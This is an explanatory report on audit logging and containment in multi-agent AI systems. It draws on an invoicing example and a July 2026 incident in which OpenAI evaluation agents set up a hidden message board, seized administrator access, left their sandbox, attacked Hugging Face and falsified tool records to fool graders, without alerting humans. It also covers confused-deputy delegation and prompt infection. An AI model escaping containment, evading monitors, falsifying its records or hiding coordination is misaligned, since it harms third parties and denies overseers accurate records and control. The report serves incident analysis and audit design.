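# Audit logging and human visibility into containment events in multi-agent AI systems

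## Agents, containment and logs: the basic concepts

Audit logging means keeping a time-ordered record of events in a computer system so that someone other than the record's producer can later establish what happened and who was responsible. Operators of ordinary computer systems have done this for decades. Audit logging is also needed in systems built from several AI agents, but it is harder there. The agents choose their own next steps and may reach things their operators meant to keep from them. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

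### A planner, a coder and a tester

An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans, acts on its surroundings, observes the outcome and starts again. The model only produces output such as text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that output into actions and feeds the results back. A tool call is one such action. The model names a tool and gives its inputs (such as a command to run or a page to fetch), and the harness carries out the call. The harness is therefore a convenient place to keep a record.

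A multi-agent system has several agents that can affect what the others do or know, whether or not anyone designed it that way. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, few were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Coding tools were an exception, because they start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Elsewhere, agents working for different employees could still interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

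Suppose a company asks an AI system to repair a fault in its invoicing software. A planner agent splits the request in two. It gives one part to a coding agent, which edits the program, and the other to a testing agent, which runs the program's tests. The planner is an orchestrator, which means it assigns work to other agents and combines their results. Delegation means handing over a piece of work, along with some of the authority needed to do it.

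Containment is the set of technical limits on what each agent can reach or change. The coding agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where it can change files without affecting anything outside. Network rules let it reach only the company's internal store of software packages, and it has no access to the customer database. The testing agent has its own sandbox and can query that database, because some tests need real invoices. All three agents can read and write to one shared folder.

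### What counts as a containment event

A containment event is an attempted or successful crossing of one of those limits, or the imposing, changing or lifting of an agent's isolation. The invoicing job could produce all of these in one afternoon.

The coding agent needs a package that the internal store lacks, so it requests the package from a public website, and the network rules block the connection. Security practice has long treated such blocked attempts as worth recording, even when nothing gets out. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987), written for US government computers, lists discovering repeated attempts to bypass protection as one of the five goals of an audit mechanism.

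Next, the coding agent finds a database password that a programmer left in an old settings file and uses it to read customer records. This is a successful crossing. It may well leave less evidence than the blocked attempt did, because the database received a valid password and returned the records as it would for any user with one.

An operator notices and isolates the agent, a step also called quarantine. The operator withdraws the agent's credentials, cuts its connections to the other agents and the shared folder, and preserves its files and memory for inspection. *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (Kent and Souppaya, 2006) describes a closely related measure in conventional security, network quarantine servers, which move computers that fail a security check onto a separate part of the network and log which computers they moved and why. After changing the password and inspecting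 the agent's state, the operator lifts the isolation. The decision to lift it should have its own record, because it lets the agent do damage again.

Isolation can also fail. Reid and colleagues describe a case in which someone terminates a supervisor agent but the agents it launched keep running, unseen and uncontrolled. Here, the coding agent might have started a helper to search the code in parallel. If the operator isolated only the coding agent, the helper would keep running with a working copy of the password. A log entry that reads "coding agent isolated" would be accurate but badly misleading. A useful record has to include both the order to isolate the agent and whether the isolation took effect.

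An anomaly, by contrast, is behaviour that departs from the usual pattern, and it may be harmless. If the testing agent runs one test four hundred times in a night because the test passes and fails at random, that is perhaps expensive, but it crosses no limit. Behaviour that does cross a limit can also look normal. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), an early proposal for finding misuse in usage records, explained that an intruder with a stolen identity adds activity to an account, which may stand out, but an authorised user who abuses legitimate access may produce no abnormal pattern. A coding agent that reads three customer records with a valid password would be just as easy to miss.

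Most failures in multi-agent systems need not involve containment. For example, a user of PraisonAI, an open-source framework, reported a handoff between agents that delivered no task. The software had added the user's message to the chat history too late for the receiving agent to see it. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classes this as a handoff problem. It is an ordinary task failure that someone should fix, but it doesn't require a quarantine. Ordinary failures still belong in the record because they often explain later events. In the invoicing example, a missing package started the afternoon's events.

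### Logs, traces, transcripts and alerts

Kent and Souppaya define a log as a record of the events in an organisation's systems and networks, in which each entry concerns one event. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, call agent logs semi-structured. Some fields have a fixed form, such as the model's name or the type of step, while the messages, questions and retrieved documents are free text. Several kinds of record draw on this material for different purposes.

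| Record | What it holds | Question it helps answer | In the invoicing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Time-ordered records of events in a system | What happened here, and when? | The network filter's list of allowed and refused connections |
| Trace | Linked records of one task as it passes through agents and tools | Which path did this task take? | The repair request, from the planner to the coding agent to the package store |
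| Transcript | One agent's full run: inputs, outputs, tool calls and, where kept, its reasoning | What did this agent receive, and what did it do next? | Everything the coding agent read and wrote that afternoon |
| Alert | A notice that a rule or a monitoring model has found something worrying | Does someone need to act now? | A message to the operator about the refused connection |
| Audit log | A log for readers other than its producer | What happened, who was responsible, and can an outsider rely on the answer? | A protected record of the crossing, the isolation and the person who lifted it |

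Each step in a trace has its own identifier and the identifier of the step that started it, its "parent", so that software can rebuild the tree of steps afterwards. The meaning of "trace" varies, though. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding the causes of multi-agent failures, defines an execution trace as an ordered sequence of steps, each a single action by one agent, and adds details of the agents' prompts and tools.

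An audit log may contain the same events as any other log, but it differs in who must be able to trust it. A log that the company's engineers can edit without leaving a trace may work well for repairs but be of little use as evidence in a dispute with a customer. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls a system auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to judge its conduct, and it breaks auditability into five conditions.

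### Monitoring and auditing

Monitoring means watching a system in order to intervene, while auditing means establishing afterwards what happened. Both depend on logging, which only records events. In *A Model of Security Monitoring*, Bishop (1989) illustrated the difference between logging and auditing with a guarded building. The guard at the door does the logging by signing people in and out. At the end of the day, a clerk strikes out everyone who both entered and left, checks whether the remaining people may stay overnight, and calls the security office about anyone who may not. Bishop called all of the clerk's work auditing and distinguished "informative" auditing, which leaves the system as it is, from "responsive" auditing, which changes it, as when a computer imposes a longer wait after each failed login. Responsive auditing corresponds to what AI developers now call monitoring.

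The 1987 government guide had made much the same distinction between grades of system. In the lower grades, an administrator only had to review the audit trail after the event. From grade B3 upwards, the system had to notify the administrator as soon as suspicious events passed a threshold and, if they continued, take the least disruptive action to stop them.

Even good monitoring does not make auditing unnecessary, because an auditor needs to know what was blocked as well as what went through. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email about a customer. A policy check blocks the email, the agent changes the content, and a human approves the second version. The check works, but if the record holds only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy. The same problem arises with the coding agent if the record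 omits the refused connection. Its use of the old password then looks like an isolated act, when the agent tried it because the connection had failed.

A monitor needs the record within seconds or minutes but can often work with only part of it. An auditor can wait weeks for the record but may be unable to settle a question if an entry is missing.

### Where audit trails come from

The Anderson report of 1980 describes security audit trails as a central record first designed to support billing and other accounting. The report's unnamed client collected usage records from its machines every day, drew up audit trails weekly or monthly, and sent most of them to its own data-processing staff. The people responsible for a given database mostly did not see them. The report proposed using the same records to establish what normal use looked like and to flag departures from it. Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection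 Model* applied that idea to a system meant to detect break-ins in real time.

Kent and Souppaya's 2006 guide dates from a later period, when organisations had plenty of logs but too few people to read them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as Special Publication 800-92, and it covers the generation, transmission, storage, analysis and disposal of logs. NIST's draft replacement, the *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023), covers only planning, not the use of log data. According to NIST's project page, *Log Management* (2021, last updated November 2025), the institute was still working through public comments on the draft. The 2006 guide therefore remains in force, although it is twenty years old and predates AI agents of this kind.

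The hardest case in the 1980 Anderson report is the "clandestine user", who gains control of a machine below the level where recording takes place and so leaves no entries. The report proposed keeping an independent trail for each major component, since an intruder would then have to subvert every point along the route. Kent and Souppaya similarly advise treating logs from a successfully attacked machine with particular caution and checking other logs too. A coding agent that has taken over its own sandbox may be able to alter any log inside it, but would find it much harder to alter the network filter's log outside. The Anderson report acknowledged that separate trails also make more work for the people who compile and use them.

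### Why many agents are harder to log than one

With several agents, that extra work becomes a large part of the problem, because the information needed to reconstruct a task is spread across the agents' separate contexts and no single record holds all of it. Reid and colleagues call this condition "distributed multi-agent state."

Delegation can make it hard to trace responsibility for an action. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent A that delegates a task to an agent B, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service, which returns sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or that B chose the add-on while running. Delegation can also get an action past a limit without any refusal. Suppose the coding agent had never found the old password and had instead asked the testing agent to fetch the customer records. The testing agent has permission, and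 models generally do not check whether the sender of an instruction has the authority to give it, so it would comply. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. The database log would show an authorised agent making an authorised query, and only the message between the two agents would show that the coding agent had requested it.

Faults also travel through messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak in which a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence. A flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. An error in the tester's output may therefore have begun two agents earlier. Attackers can use the same route. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes "prompt infection", in which malicious instructions spread from agent to agent like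 a computer virus.

Messages between agents can be logged, but an error can also spread through a shared file without any further message. The AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, gives agents from several companies a shared digital environment, and in mid-2025 four of them were organising an event there. Reid and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet found no list and created an empty file with a suitable name in the shared file system. Every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The agents searched for four days, although humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find, and each spent more than eight hours on the search.

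An ordinary trace would probably miss that. It follows the links between a step and the step that started it, and a file that one agent writes on Monday and another reads on Thursday creates no such link unless the system is set up to record both events. Few systems seem to do this. Wang and colleagues found that existing tools record local activity in detail but interactions across agents much less consistently. They add that records from both ends of an interaction are not enough if nothing preserves the relation between them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), another survey, found few trace formats that cover messages between agents, memory reads and writes, and changes to outside systems together. In the invoicing example, the main concern is the shared folder, because the operator can cut the coding agent off from it, but whatever that agent has already written there stays available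 to the other two.

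## The July 2026 OpenAI incident: what was recorded, who saw it and when

The shared folder in the invoicing example had a real counterpart at OpenAI in 2026. The company trained and tested models in sandboxes with little or no internet access. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI gave them a shared store of software packages, which ran on a commercial program called Artifactory. Agents began leaving notes for one another in it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August 2026, an agent first wrote a file there on 20 April. The first message followed on 12 May, when an agent asked whether any other agent had a file that its own task lacked. Over the next two months, several groups of people at OpenAI saw parts of what was happening, but they didn't put the parts together until 20 July, a week after agents had broken into Hugging Face.

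### Warnings between May and 7 July

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whether the team told anyone.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness. They also found that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but they may have expected agents instructed to attack software to set off security alarms even when behaving as intended. The responders also seem not to have known that agents had gained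 administrator access to the store the evening before.

Agent traffic then grew so heavy that the store went down late on 4 July. Responders returned after an alert on 5 July and this time found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the store offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store came online early on 6 July, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the public internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

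OpenAI wrote that the board and the significance of the messages were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time of the rebuild. Responders to the alert of 27 June had already identified the board for what it was, but OpenAI's statement can still be true if they did not pass on what they had found. The repairs of 5 and 6 July fit that explanation. Engineers removed a password that all the agents shared, blocked vulnerable paths and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer, as they would for any fault in a package store. Removing the password also took away the agents' existing means of posting, but apparently as a side effect. None of the repairs OpenAI lists deals with the fact that agents meant to work alone had been working together.

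The most detailed record was OpenAI's transcripts of the agents, which went largely unread. They included the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. According to OpenAI, the agents wrote very explicitly in this text about trying to deceive the automated graders. But the company had concentrated its monitoring of reasoning text on internal coding agents, and the system it now uses was not running on these evaluations. OpenAI has since conceded that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it has written new escalation rules.

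### How two companies found they had the same incident

Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's report mentions no internal alert during those three days. Hugging Face noticed first, because it used a language model to sort its security signals and several of them pointed to an intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but did not identify the model. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed any of OpenAI's data.

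At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with the package store. The alert did not directly concern Hugging Face, but it eventually exposed the connection. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI's table of events covers the hours in between.

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
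|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine beneath the package store |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account in the store |
| 17:11 | Workloads and storage volumes that agents had created disappear in a "cleanup" |
| 17:34 | An agent solves its assigned evaluation task |
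| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs |

OpenAI does not specify who carried out the cleanup at 17:11. If agents did, they may have removed evidence, and if responders did, they intervened earlier than the table indicates.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and its investigators had found both the outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package store. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack by asking the victim to replace the credentials.

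Containment took more than one shutdown. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family had been shut down. They later found another version of the model still running and stopped it on 29 July. The entry "coding agent isolated" in the invoicing example had the same problem on a much smaller scale.

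The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, as did most of the break-in. OpenAI does not discuss whether this slowed its response. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour while its own investigation was still under way. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The researchers could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves,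 but they could ask for more data and question staff. Their remit covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident. They also had to agree to redactions.

The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board, with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to post. Reassembled, the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with the original chain of thought. From these, the investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's own report gives neither number.

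Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did. One agent found a private key in a log and called for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the message board instead of alerting a human.

The investigators' understanding changed considerably with the data they received. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. During the second visit, they took a random sample of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and looked for their authors among the transcripts. They found only three (OpenAI later found six), so most of the relevant activity was missing. For the third visit, OpenAI searched more simply for any ExploitGym agent that had interacted with the main board,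 and supplied 1,196 transcripts that partly overlapped with the earlier set. The investigators discovered only then that agents had succeeded in falsifying some tool records, after they had already submitted two versions of their report without that finding.

### How much of the activity survived

The board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately, so each message on the board should have a matching action in some agent's transcript. Wijk and colleagues used this to estimate what was still missing. They drew 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July, excluding files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action behind each one.

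The search found the exact action that wrote 93 of the 100 messages. For six more, it found the agent that was probably or clearly responsible, but not the action. It found no author for the remaining message. Because agents in the dataset accounted for about 99 of the 100 messages, the investigators believe these agents produced well over 95% of the board's activity. They estimate that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of the activity, since they recorded the writing of just 93 messages.

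Those figures differ mostly because the transcripts are incomplete. Some transcripts ended while the agent, or a program it had started, was still posting. Others lost material in container resets, which returned an agent's sandbox to an earlier state and erased the agent's memory and recent transcript. The resets did not erase messages on the board, and one agent wrote in its reasoning about finding messages of its own that it did not remember sending. A separate calculation suggested that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board, which agrees fairly well with the tracing result.

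With a sample of only 100 messages, sampling error alone would allow a true figure between about 86% and 97%. The test also did not cover messages that agents sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through the package store, which the investigators found plausible but did not check carefully. Agents also exchanged files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face, but the investigators believe this traffic was a small minority of the total.

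OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had again gained administrator access to the store. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never succeed. However, they had no transcripts from 19 July and could not rule out changes to the board that day.

Even where an action survived, the transcript did not show when it took place. Each transcript had only an approximate start and end time, and OpenAI said it did not have enough time or computing power to reconstruct when individual actions happened. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the time, for instance in a web server's reply, and estimated the times of the actions in between. Many of these clock readings existed only because agents had internet access they were not supposed to have.

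The estimated times were accurate where readings were plentiful. When the investigators hid about 139,000 known times and predicted each from its neighbours, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of predictions fell within five minutes. But readings tended to cluster, so the test overrepresented easy cases. Its largest error was about nine hours, which can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect between agents. In one transcript, an act of falsification appeared to come before the founding of the message board. The investigators suspect a wrong time, a misordered transcript or a false detection.

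### AI analysts and their errors

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. These agents often managed other agents, and together they wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The work used about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits free, and the investigators took no payment for their time.

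The analysts made serious mistakes. One omitted a large amount of data from an early draft of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

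GPT-5.6 Sol may also have had a conflict of interest in reviewing the agents' conduct, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have. They checked what they could by hand and concluded that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They did not have that time, and without AI help they would have had to leave most of the record unread. Their totals are therefore best treated as estimates, particularly where a count depends on an AI analyst's judgement of what an agent was trying to do.

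### Two accounts of whether the records were sound

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained some falsified records of what an agent's tool had done. Every case that Wijk and colleagues found was a small and obvious test. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher because their search missed some known cases. They also could not rule out subtler falsification, which would by design be harder to detect.

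OpenAI's account sounds more reassuring. The company acknowledges that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had managed to change an entry in its real transcript after the event. Agents did edit log files inside their own containers, but OpenAI kept the real transcripts through a different mechanism. If OpenAI meant that no one had altered its stored logs, the evidence up to 13 July supports its account. But an unaltered log can still contain false statements, such as a testing agent's report that all the tests passed when none ran.

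OpenAI's statement about graders also holds up. The agents falsified records because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and check how they had solved the task. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the false entries could hardly have misled a grader.

The claim about monitors is harder to accept. A monitor that read the transcripts given to the investigators would have read the false entries too. OpenAI may have a separate record of what the tools did that the agents could not alter, but its report does not describe one. OpenAI probably knew of the finding, because the investigators sent it a draft on 19 August, a week before both reports came out. On the published evidence, the two accounts are consistent about graders and about later editing of the logs. They are inconsistent about monitors unless OpenAI has such a record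 or was using "affected" in a narrow sense. Neither party has publicly resolved this. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

The practical harm was probably small, because the preparations for falsifying a record remained visible in the transcript, and both reports found little sign that agents were trying to deceive people rather than automated checks. But a reader who noticed the preparations could not rely on the tool records that followed.

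### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face had to work without the agents' transcripts. On 27 July it published a detailed timeline covering about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 groups, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduced the timeline's summary.

Hugging Face's own logs supplied only part of this. The agents ran much of the attack from an outside sandbox they had taken over, which a customer of the cloud company Modal had set up. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from that sandbox. It then compared these with records from its own dataset-processing machines and public interface. Because the agents controlled the sandbox, its logs were the kind of source that Kent and Souppaya advise treating with caution. The comparison could confirm only actions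 that had also left a trace in Hugging Face's own records.

According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face reconstructed 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. Another company's separately gathered records show that messages on the agents' board also peaked on 11 July.

Hugging Face also used AI to read its logs and finished in hours work that it said would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The METR and Redwood investigators ran into similar filters at OpenAI, but OpenAI could turn those filters off.

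Hugging Face had little direct evidence of motive in its record of actions. It inferred that "the agent", in the singular, wanted to steal the solutions to its test. The transcripts show hundreds of agents with a somewhat different aim. Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. The analyst judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, but they too concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how to trick the scorer. OpenAI, which had the transcripts, still describes the agents as looking for solutions.

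### What OpenAI's report leaves out

On 3 August, the security specialist Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. OpenAI's report, published three weeks later, covers only technical lessons, not legal responsibility.

The omissions about people and decisions matter more for audit records. The table of key events at the end of OpenAI's report gives times to the minute for dozens of agent actions and several responder actions, but it omits the internal team's observation in May, the alert of 27 June and the advice to let the run continue. The body of the report mentions all three without giving times, reasons or the roles of the people who received the information. OpenAI wrote that it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The outside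 investigators could not examine OpenAI's response, so the account of who knew what relies on the company's own statements.

The public record also does not show who or what caused a large fraction of the agents on the board to stop at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. All eleven agents that the AI analysts had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that morning, and activity fell sharply more than a day before Hugging Face locked out the rest. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed the runs, but they did not examine the ends of those transcripts and do not know the cause. OpenAI's report does not mention the stoppage, which may have done more to contain the attack than any step OpenAI had taken by then.

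## What a record of a containment event should contain

A record with one field for the decision-maker would have shown who or what stopped so many of OpenAI's agents at once on 12 July. To choose such fields in advance, a system's designers must know what an auditor will need to establish. Nian and colleagues derive one condition of auditability from each part of an auditor's verdict. The auditor should be able to name an action, describe its context, decide whether it broke a rule, identify who was responsible and explain why the evidence is trustworthy.

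### Five conditions for an audit

| Condition | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | *Action coverage rate*: share of relevant actions that appear in the record. *Record fidelity*: for those that appear, the average share of necessary fields that survive |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | *Lifecycle phase coverage*: share of the run's phases that the record shows. *Gap burden*: total length of the missing phases, in time or steps |
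| Policy checkability | Did it comply with the rules? | *Structural policy decidability rate*: share of rules that the record can settle either way. *Audit detection latency*: time from a violation until the record makes it possible to establish |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | *Attribution completeness*: share of relevant actions with a full chain of responsibility. *Attribution chain depth*: average number of links recovered |
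| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Strength of the protection against undetected changes, and the time needed to verify it |

Relevant actions include tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations. Coverage means an action appears in the record, and fidelity means the record's fields contain enough detail for someone to reconstruct the action. A log that notes every database call but omits the queries and results has full coverage of those calls but very low fidelity.

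Suppose the coding agent in the invoicing example took four relevant actions: it requested a package and was refused, opened the old settings file, queried the customer database and started a helper. The log omits the refused request, so coverage is three out of four, or 75%. Reconstructing an action takes four fields: the agent, the time, the exact command and the result. Two of the logged entries have all four, but the database entry has only the agent and the time, so fidelity is the average of 100%, 100% and 50%, or 83%. Despite these scores, the log lacks the event that started the trouble and does not show which customers' data the agent read. Both measures count all actions equally, so a log can score high even when it lacks the most important entry.

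The measures for phases and responsibility come in similar pairs. Two systems may each show nine phases out of ten even though one has lost a single step and the other a thousand, and this difference appears only in the gap burden. The full chain of responsibility runs from the helper through the coding agent and the planner to the employee who requested the repair. If the log stops at the coding agent, the action adds two links to the average depth but doesn't count towards completeness.

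Nian and colleagues define a run as auditable if it meets thresholds that the operator chooses for the main measures, but they offer no guidance on setting those thresholds. The test also omits detection latency, so a system can pass even if its records become usable only long after an incident. Such records may satisfy an auditor, but they come too late to help an operator who has to contain an agent.

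### How one missing field makes a rule uncheckable

A structural policy is a rule that a program can check against the record, such as "this tool requires prior approval". The check has three possible results: the action complied, it violated the rule, or the record cannot settle the matter. Nian and colleagues prove that a verdict requires every field needed to decide the rule to be among those preserved across the steps that could help decide it. If any needed field is missing, the rule is undecidable, and further entries help only if they supply that field.

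To check the rule "release from isolation needs human approval", an auditor needs the times of the approval and the release, the approver's identity, and proof that the approver was a person. Suppose a company's log lists 40 releases in a year, each with the agent, the time and the restored permissions, but no approver. The auditor cannot tell how many of the 40 complied. Logging every later tool call by the released agents would add millions of entries but would not help the auditor check whether a person had approved each release.

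If a record has a mandatory approver field, an entry of "Approver: none" shows a violation. Without the field, reviewers can't tell from the log whether anyone gave approval. Even with it, "Approver: ops-team" may not show whether a person approved, because both staff and scripts can use a shared account.

The proposition is nearly true by definition, but it is slightly too strict for compound rules. If the rule also requires a new database password before release, and the log shows the old password still in use, the release broke the rule regardless of who approved it. Splitting the rule in two avoids this problem. Compliance is generally harder to establish than violation. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that one authenticated action, compared with a complete list of the agent's permissions, can disprove a claim of compliance. Supporting the claim requires independent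 records that would have shown any violation.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log listing only each action, its time and whether the system permitted it is not enough to determine whether a human could have intervened. That depends on whether someone with the authority to stop the agent had enough time to do so. Determining whether protected data left the system also requires entries that classify both the data and the destination.

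### Six projects and an attempt to recover missing logs

Nian and colleagues also looked for signs of the problem in practice, though they did not measure auditability directly. They used results from Agent Audit, a program that searches code for security weaknesses, on six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. Agent Audit reported 617 weaknesses and rated 269 critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it.

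The paper argues that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but a project can check its inputs badly and still keep a thorough log. The count also calls for caution, because a later version of the program produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and automatic sorting dismissed 615 of them as likely false positives. The survey is evidence of weak security in the six projects, but it doesn't show how many of them keep adequate records.

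In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, the same group (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an auditor can tell which agent wrote each part of a text when the logs are gone. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the model's choice of each next token, which leaves a faint statistical watermark in its text. An auditor who holds all the keys scores short stretches of the final text against each one and looks for the points where the best match changes. In tests with four to six agents, arranged in a star, a chain or a tree, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Language models given only the text assigned at most 32% correctly. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, reached 74% to 84%, so much of the benefit comes from watermarking in general.

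Finding the cause of a failure was harder. With the agents' names intact, three standard methods identified the responsible agent in 35% to 54% of failed runs. Removing the names cut this to between 0% and 4%, and restoring them from the marks raised it to between 22% and 24%. This recovery was modest, since guessing at random among four agents would be right 25% of the time.

The method assumes that every agent carries a mark and that nobody tries to remove or forge one. It also covers only text, so if the coding agent reads a customer record and never mentions it, the final text contains nothing to recover. The researchers accept that recovery cannot replace logging.

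### Fields for an isolation record

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises what compliance guidance expects in an audit entry: the agent's identity, the human who authorised the action, the data accessed and its classification, the operation, the result of the policy check and a protected timestamp. The guidance also stresses recording the event when it happens instead of reconstructing it at the end of the task. This is especially important for isolation, because isolating an agent changes what the record describes. Once an operator has revoked an agent's credentials, it may be impossible to look up what permissions the agent had.

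The table below lists the fields for an isolation record, filled in for the case where the coding agent had started a helper.

| Field | Why an auditor needs it | Entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and evidence | To judge whether the isolation was justified | 14:02, network filter refused a connection to a public package site. 14:06, login to customer database with an old password; three records read. Links to both log entries |
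| Detector and version | To test whether the same check would work again | Network filter, rule set 14, flagged the refusal. Nothing flagged the login; the operator found it at 14:21 |
| Rule applied | To check the decision against the policy then in force | "Coding agents may not read customer data", policy version 7 |
| Who or what decided | To separate human decisions from automatic ones | R. Lind, duty operator, 14:23 |
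| Agent identity and permissions at that moment | To establish what the agent could do and for whom it was working | Coding agent, instance 412, started by planner 409 for J. Marsh in accounts. Could edit the invoicing code, use the package store and write to the shared folder. No permission for the database |
| Scope of the isolation | To find any routes left open | Cut off from planner, testing agent, package store and shared folder. Ordered 14:23, confirmed 14:24. Helper 415 still running; isolated 14:31 |
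| Credentials revoked | To establish when stolen or misused access ended | Package-store and shared-folder credentials, 14:24. Database password replaced, 14:40 |
| Tasks in progress | To find half-finished work | Invoicing repair; two files edited but untested. Planner's task paused |
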